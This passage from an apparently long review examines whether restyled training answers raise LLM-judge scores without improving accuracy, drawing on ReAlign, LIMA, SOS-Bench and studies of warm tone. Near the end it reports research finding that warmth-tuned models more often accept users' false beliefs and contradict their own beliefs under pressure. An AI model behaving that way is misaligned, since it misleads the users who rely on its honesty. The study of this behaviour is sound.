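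Length-controlled results from fine-tuning support the same conclusion. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on answers without their instructions. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned on both instructions and answers, while the base model won 2.4%. The answers contain information as well as style, so neither experiment can separate the effects of the two. A cleaner test would give the model the same correct answers in plain and restyled form and report the length-controlled win rate for each.

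### Controlling pointwise ratings

For pointwise ratings like those of URIAL and RIDE, a researcher can fit the length regression to pairs of answers. Suppose a judge has rated a plain and a restyled answer to each question. For question i, the regression is:

rating differenceᵢ = δ + λ × length differenceᵢ + errorᵢ

Both differences are the restyled answer's value minus the plain answer's value. The coefficient λ is the number of rating points associated with each extra word, and δ is the expected gain when the two answers are the same length.

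When estimating how length affects ratings, it is important to compare answers to the same question. An easy factual question might get a 30-word answer rated 5, while a difficult planning task gets a 300-word answer rated 3. A regression that pooled all the answers could make length appear to lower ratings, when the real cause is task difficulty.

The regression needs individual ratings and lengths, but published averages can still show how large the length effect would have to be to explain an entire gain. Here are three examples on the 1–5 scale:

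| Comparison | Gain in rating | Extra words | Points per 100 words needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL over plain examples (Lin) | 1.15 | 113 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7b, RIDE's hybrid set over unrestyled examples (Hua) | 0.85 | 14 | 6.3 |
| Mistral-7b, RIDE's factuality set over URIAL on AlpacaEval (Hua) | 0.22 | 80 | 0.27 |

A constant bonus per word can't explain RIDE's lead over unrestyled examples, because it would have to be 6.3 points per 100 words on a scale that spans only four. A much smaller bonus, about a quarter of a point per 100 words, would remove RIDE's lead over URIAL. The bonus needed to explain URIAL's lead over plain examples is large but possible, especially since the plain answers were short enough that they may have left out useful detail.

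A study would need many questions to estimate δ well. As an invented example, suppose restyled answers are 80 words longer on average, with a standard deviation of 80 words, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 800 questions, the standard error of δ would be about 0.05 points, small enough to detect a gain of 0.2. With 80 questions, it would be about 0.16.

As with win rates, the lengths have to overlap, because otherwise δ depends on extending the line beyond the data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where necessary. A restyling study could request a random length for each answer. This would also stop the model's knowledge of a topic from determining how much it writes, but useful detail would still count as length.

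A straight line may be too simple, because adding 100 words to a 50-word answer probably matters more than adding them to a 450-word one. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead fit a smooth curve to reward models' scores for answers of different lengths, estimating each point mainly from answers of similar length. They then subtract the curve from the scores. This raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on RewardBench, which tests whether they score the better of two answers higher. They fitted the curves to 5,970 answers on RewardBench and about 150,000 on AlpacaEval.

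Their method assumes that, on average, answer quality doesn't depend on length. That assumption is risky for restyled answers, which often contain more explanation. A single curve fitted to plain and restyled answers together would also include some of the benefit of restyling, because restyled answers are usually longer. A separate term for the prompt, like δ in the simpler regression, would reduce this problem as long as the plain and restyled answers overlap in length.

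## Restyling measured by tests with checkable answers

Length control can't separate useful detail from padding because it relies only on the judge's verdicts. Tests with checkable answers avoid that problem. If the right answer is 72, a program checks for 72, and a friendly greeting or a bold heading doesn't raise the score. Reformatted data has produced one large gain on such tests, in maths, but several kinds of training that improved results with judges left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

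### What an answer key misses

Tests with answer keys measure only part of what people want from an assistant. A bare "72" gets the same mark as a clear explanation that a pupil could learn from. A tactful letter or advice about a difficult colleague can't have an answer key, so these tests largely don't measure readability, tone or open-ended help. Restyling may therefore have improved the responses even if the score is unchanged.

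Style can also affect how answers are marked. *Reformatted Alignment*, for example, checks maths answers by taking the last number in the reply, so a correct solution that ends with a remark about another number would be marked wrong. Tests of factual recall often require an exact match with a short answer, which puts models that give conversational replies at a disadvantage.

Other tests have a language model compare each reply with an answer key. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-answer pairs as right or wrong. Changes to the judge's design rarely affected the accuracy of the marks, but did affect their leniency. A detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. It's therefore safest to compare two systems only when the same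 model has marked both with the same prompt.

### How ReAlign rewrites a dataset

ReAlign divides requests into 46 tasks, such as writing an email, correcting code or solving a maths puzzle. Its developers wrote a format for each task by hand, after looking at the formatting weaknesses of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard and at what users preferred. The maths format consists of a short analysis, a list of steps, a list of explanations, the result and a conclusion.

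A classifier assigns each question to a task, and it was right on 78% of its test questions. For five tasks that depend on knowledge, including open questions and fact checking, a program adds the top five Google search results. GPT-3.5 Turbo then decides whether the format suits the question and, if so, rewrites the answer using the format and any search results. Answers for some tasks, such as stories and poems, stay unchanged.

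ReAlign uses a few rules to filter out failed rewrites. It keeps the original answer if the rewrite is less than half as long, and for exam questions outside maths, it rejects rewrites that lack the correct result. GPT-3.5 Turbo produces two versions of each rewrite, and ReAlign keeps the longer one, which builds a slight preference for length into the data.

### Small gains from the judges

The developers reformatted three general datasets, fine-tuned two base models on the original and reformatted versions, and scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-3.5) and MT-Bench (judged by GPT-4).

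| Base model and dataset | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, reformatted | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, Open-Platypus | 55.7% | 58.2% | 5.94 | 5.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, No Robots | 44.3% | 48.1% | 5.48 | 5.62 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, Alpaca | 46.1% | 49.2% | 4.86 | 5.27 |
| Mistral-7B, Open-Platypus | 59.6% | 61.3% | 6.58 | 6.80 |
| Mistral-7B, No Robots | 44.2% | 48.3% | 5.44 | 5.46 |
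| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 51.2% | 52.7% | 5.66 | 5.76 |

A win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so none of these gains is convincing alone, but all six are positive. ReAlign substantially changed only 16% to 30% of the answers in each dataset, so one would also expect the gains to be small.

Longer training answers can't explain the No Robots gains, since the average stayed at 212 tokens. In Open-Platypus the average fell from 225 tokens to 207. The models' own answers may still have become longer, but *Reformatted Alignment* doesn't report their length.

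The only drop on MT-Bench came from the second turn of the conversation, where the score of LLaMA-2-13B trained on Open-Platypus fell from 5.16 to 4.86. ReAlign rewrites only single-turn exchanges, and its developers acknowledge that this could harm performance in later turns.

The developers also asked people and GPT-4 which model's answers were more readable. Both favoured the model trained on the reformatted data, but people called more ties. They suggest that the better structure may have led GPT-4 to focus on "surface formats" while people read more carefully. That is plausible, but people may also have called more ties because they cared less about layout.

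An ablation (a test that removes one part of the method) on Open-Platypus separates the effect of reformatting from that of the search results. "Judged average" combines the judges' scores, and "knowledge" is accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice tests. "Factuality" is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 10, of responses to 100 factual questions, with the correct answers provided to GPT-4.

| Training data | Judged average | Knowledge | Factuality |
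|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.18 | 39.65 | 5.1 |
| Reformatted without search results | 6.18 | 40.6 | 5.3 |
| Reformatted with search results | 6.24 | 41.35 | 5.5 |

Reformatting alone didn't raise the judged average, but it produced about half of the small gains in knowledge and factuality. If reformatting mainly pleased judges, we would expect the reverse. But the differences are so small that they may well be noise.

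### A large gain in maths

The results are much stronger for two maths datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). ReAlign rewrote every training answer in both. These are the percentages of test problems that the models then got right:

| Trained on | Tested on | LLaMA-2-13B, original | LLaMA-2-13B, reformatted | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
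| GSM8K | GSM8K | 46.8 | 56.6 | 57.6 | 62.5 |
| GSM8K | MATH | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 14.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| MATH | MATH | 6.1 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 15.3 |

LLaMA-2-13B gained 9.9 points on GSM8K, or about 130 more correct answers out of 1,319. That is far too many to attribute to the choice of test questions, and no judge's preferences affected the score. But the average training answer also grew from 131 tokens to 328, so ReAlign's developers tested whether length caused the gain. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo add detailed explanations to the original answers without using ReAlign's format, and they also tried two variants of the format.

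| GSM8K training answers | Average tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | 46.8 | 61.3 |
| Original with explanations | 342 | 48.6 | 53.4 |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.6 | 68.2 |
| ReAlign, words and calculations kept apart | Not reported | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| ReAlign, special markers around equations | Not reported | 57.0 | 63.6 |

The added explanations made the answers slightly longer than ReAlign's, but they raised LLaMA-2-13B's score by only 1.8 points and lowered Mistral's by 7.9. Length alone is therefore not enough, and the paper concludes that a well-organised format matters more.

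That conclusion is reasonable if "format" includes the order of the reasoning. ReAlign's maths format tells the model to analyse the problem before solving it, which is more than layout. The MATH results also support the conclusion less clearly, since the explanations scored slightly higher than ReAlign on LLaMA-2-13B (7.3% against 7.1%) with shorter answers.

The developers also argue that formats people find natural work best, but their evidence comes from Mistral. On LLaMA-2-13B, the version with special markers, which they consider less natural, scored slightly higher than the standard one. The Mistral figures are also rather unstable. The main results and this ablation give different scores for what appear to be the same two training sets. The reformatted set scores 62.5% in one table and 68.2% in the other.

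The abstract attributes the LLaMA-2-13B gain to "merely" reformatting the responses, without additional data. But GPT-3.5 Turbo added roughly 200 tokens per answer, so the models were partly learning from a stronger model's worked solutions. The result is good evidence that rewriting maths answers helps, but weaker evidence that changing their style does.

### When the extra length does some of the work

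A longer worked solution can make a model more accurate because the model can use what it has already written. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. A model that writes "48 / 2 = 24" can use the written 24 when it adds the two months, while a model that answers immediately has to do both steps without writing anything down.

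Length is still a mediator on these tests, but its effect is one that users want. If 7 points of a 10-point gain in accuracy came from longer working, controlling for length would remove them, even though the model solves 7 more problems in every 100. Looking thorough earns no credit against an answer key, so the score has no such bias to correct. Longer answers do take more time and cost more money, which is a reason to report length alongside accuracy, but not to subtract its effect.

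Prompts can have the same kind of effect. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a tuned chat model, several system prompts. It solved 39.0% of GSM8K problems with a prompt that prioritised direct answers and 64.6% with a long prompt asking for warmth. They think the long prompt's detail probably helped the model structure its reasoning. The direct prompt may also have discouraged it from showing its working. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 91.5% to 84.6% as the prompts became warmer, so a change of prompt that helps one model can hurt another.

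### Models that sounded like ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) is the best-known early warning about judging models by style. Several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models in the same way, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations and answers, most of them from public websites. About 70 crowd workers then compared their best model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, and rated roughly 70% of that model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

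The models had learned the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 classed 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong.

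Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, went down:

| Training | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models also did not improve on MMLU or on a coding test. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches style much more readily than ability, and that using a better base model helps far more than adding more imitation data.

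The fall on Natural Questions may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match, and Gudibande and colleagues point to a tension between conversational training and this kind of benchmark. The training that helped used answers of just a few words, so it may have helped partly by teaching the expected format. The lack of gain on MMLU isn't universal, since Zheng and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's score by fine-tuning it on shared conversations.

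Still, the study shows that ratings can rise substantially without a matching rise in accuracy. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so comparing the two did not reveal the problem.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The imitation results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training mostly teaches it style and format. LIMA proposed this hypothesis after a model trained on only 1,000 examples got good ratings. The case for restyled demonstrations rests on the same idea.

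Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's general examples or the same number of examples from a single task. They measured accuracy and also had GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers, using LIMA's own judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA | Accuracy, task data | LIMA preferred | Task data preferred |
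|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA (questions that need two facts) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answer in 84.4% of comparisons, although that model was right on only 14.7% of the problems and the task-trained model was right on 46.5%. The task-trained model must therefore have been right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems (46.5 minus 14.7). Even if the 15.6% of comparisons that the LIMA model didn't win were all on those problems, GPT-4o still preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16% of the problems.

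On SubQA the judge and the answer key agreed. The difference from GSM8K may come from how the task-trained answers looked. The SubQA training answers include an announcement of step-by-step work and end with a plain statement of the result. The GSM8K answers contain asterisks and end in a row of hash signs followed by a number, which would look odd to anyone who didn't know the format.

Raghavendra and colleagues then fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of task data. Accuracy followed a power law:

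accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. The law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it described results up to about 10,000 examples.

Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. ReAlign found a similar pattern with the Alpaca data. Reformatting 5% of the answers produced 67% of the gain in judge scores that came from reformatting all of them, but knowledge scores kept improving as the share of reformatted answers grew.

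Training on two-step reasoning also improved the model's use of new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained two models on 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. The model that had already been trained on two-step reasoning correctly answered 55% of the two-step questions about these events, compared with 37% for the base model without that earlier training, a difference that is hard to attribute to style.

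*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports a different form of the hypothesis. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. With a pre-trained model available, programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong results in maths, translation and following instructions. Adapting the model therefore takes little information, though that information may concern more than style. This is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' results if it takes many examples to find the right few kilobytes.

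Learning a format can also prepare a model to learn to reason. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter base model learned the structure of an answer from a small amount of training on form alone. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results then improved its reasoning. On this account, training on style makes later gains in reasoning possible, but the gains themselves come from reinforcement learning.

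### SOS-Bench

The comparisons so far use a few tests each. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, with 152,380 questions that have known answers. They divided these into three groups:

- *world knowledge*, which also includes maths, coding and reasoning
- *instruction following*, such as whether an answer meets a stated word limit
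- *safety*, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests and avoids stereotypes

*Style Outweighs Substance* compared models' scores on SOS-Bench with their scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge. The models all started from Llama-3-8B, and some were trained with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training data | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard |
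|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Before DPO, the Magpie model's score from the judge was four times the Tulu model's, but it scored lower in all three groups of tests with checkable answers. In every case, DPO raised the judge's score and lowered the knowledge score by 1 to 2 points. Its effects on instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety scores improved, but only the Magpie model's gain was large.

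Feuer and colleagues write in their abstract that LLM judges' preferences "do not correlate" with these concrete measures. Across eight leading commercial and open models, however, they report that Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two large collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other, and Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes. With only eight models, the true correlation behind the 0.51 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the data can't establish whether a useful relationship exists.

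### How judges weigh style against correctness

Feuer and colleagues also changed the prompt to have the judge rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the models' style scores correlated with their overall scores at 0.999, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

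This doesn't prove that the judges cared only about style. The prompt defined good style as varied and friendly, and told the judges to mark down long lists, generic introductions and neat summaries. Much of URIAL's template has those faults, so a high style score isn't evidence that the judges were rewarding the template. The judges also rated style last, just before the overall verdict, and may have chosen a rating to match the verdict they were about to give. Rating the criteria in a random order would test this.

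GPT-4o's ratings of correctness, completeness and style also overlapped heavily. In a factor analysis of 12,000 of its judgments, used to look for common causes behind the correlated ratings, all three depended about equally on one general factor. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes this as a common weakness of LLM judges, which often conflate separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. If this is a halo effect, where one quality influences the ratings of the others, the correlations can't show which quality caused it.

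Their other experiment is stronger because it edited the answers. Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from the Magpie model with DPO and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score it lost:

| Change to the answers | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, penalized rudeness far more than an error. This supports the claim that style can outweigh correctness, but the comparison isn't quite even. The sarcastic tone affected the whole answer, while the factual change affected one statement. In the published example, that change reversed a single tip about formatting data in an answer of several hundred words. The shortened answers had also lost some content, such as tips and code comments. Many readers would probably prefer a long answer with one mistake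 to a correct one that mocks them, unless they were going to act on the mistake.

### Does a warmer tone make a model less accurate?

URIAL and RIDE both encourage a friendly tone. More recent studies have tested the effects of such a tone using questions with checkable answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's answers in 1,617 conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five chat models on the rewritten conversations.

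The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average across four tests, with increases of 4.9 points on trivia and 8.6 on medical questions. Their answers were shorter than before, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase to 7.0 points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief. Most of the models did about as well as before on MMLU and GSM8K, so the extra errors seem to reflect a tendency to state or accept falsehoods more than a general loss of ability.

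To check that fine-tuning itself wasn't causing the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and added a control missing from Ibrahim and colleagues' work, in which models were trained on the original answers with no change of tone. Their results for three models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA average to a loss of about 6 points, whether the training answers were original or warm. In this experiment, the loss came from the training data, and making the answers warmer did not add to it.

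The two results may be compatible. A cold, direct style may itself have helped with factual questions enough to hide a loss from fine-tuning. Alternatively, Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning may have done more damage because they used ten times as many conversations and mostly smaller models. Running the no-change control on Ibrahim and colleagues' own data and models would help to settle this.

Shi and colleagues' next experiment suggests that warmth can do harm. Training on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions removed most of the losses in maths and factual recall, but the warm version still lowered all three models' MASK scores by 9 to 23 points. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A version that used warmth only for emotional support did better on MASK with every model. A friendly greeting is much milder than the warmth in these studies, so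 they give a reason to test URIAL's tone but don't show that it causes errors.

### Where judged and checkable gains agree

Judge scores and test accuracy tend to agree when a change helps the model to produce an answer at all, or to work one out in a form that the judge can follow. SubQA is the clearest example, while RIDE's few extra correct answers on objective questions are weaker evidence. ReAlign improved both scores, but the judged gains came from models trained on general datasets and the large accuracy gains from models trained on maths datasets. Nobody scored the maths-trained models with a judge, so it's unclear whether their judge scores would have improved too.

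Judge scores and scores on tests with checkable answers diverge when training teaches a model what a good answer looks like without making it any better at finding one. This happened with the ChatGPT imitations, with LIMA on maths problems, and with DPO, where the judge's score rose while the knowledge score fell slightly.

The same layout can improve accuracy on some tasks but not others. A numbered list of calculations makes the model write down each result before using it in the next step. Numbering a list of renewable energy sources has no such effect, since the items rarely depend on earlier ones. Restyled demonstrations should therefore help accuracy most where the format makes the model write out intermediate steps, and least on questions of fact. Scoring the same answers to both kinds of question with a judge and with an answer key would test this.
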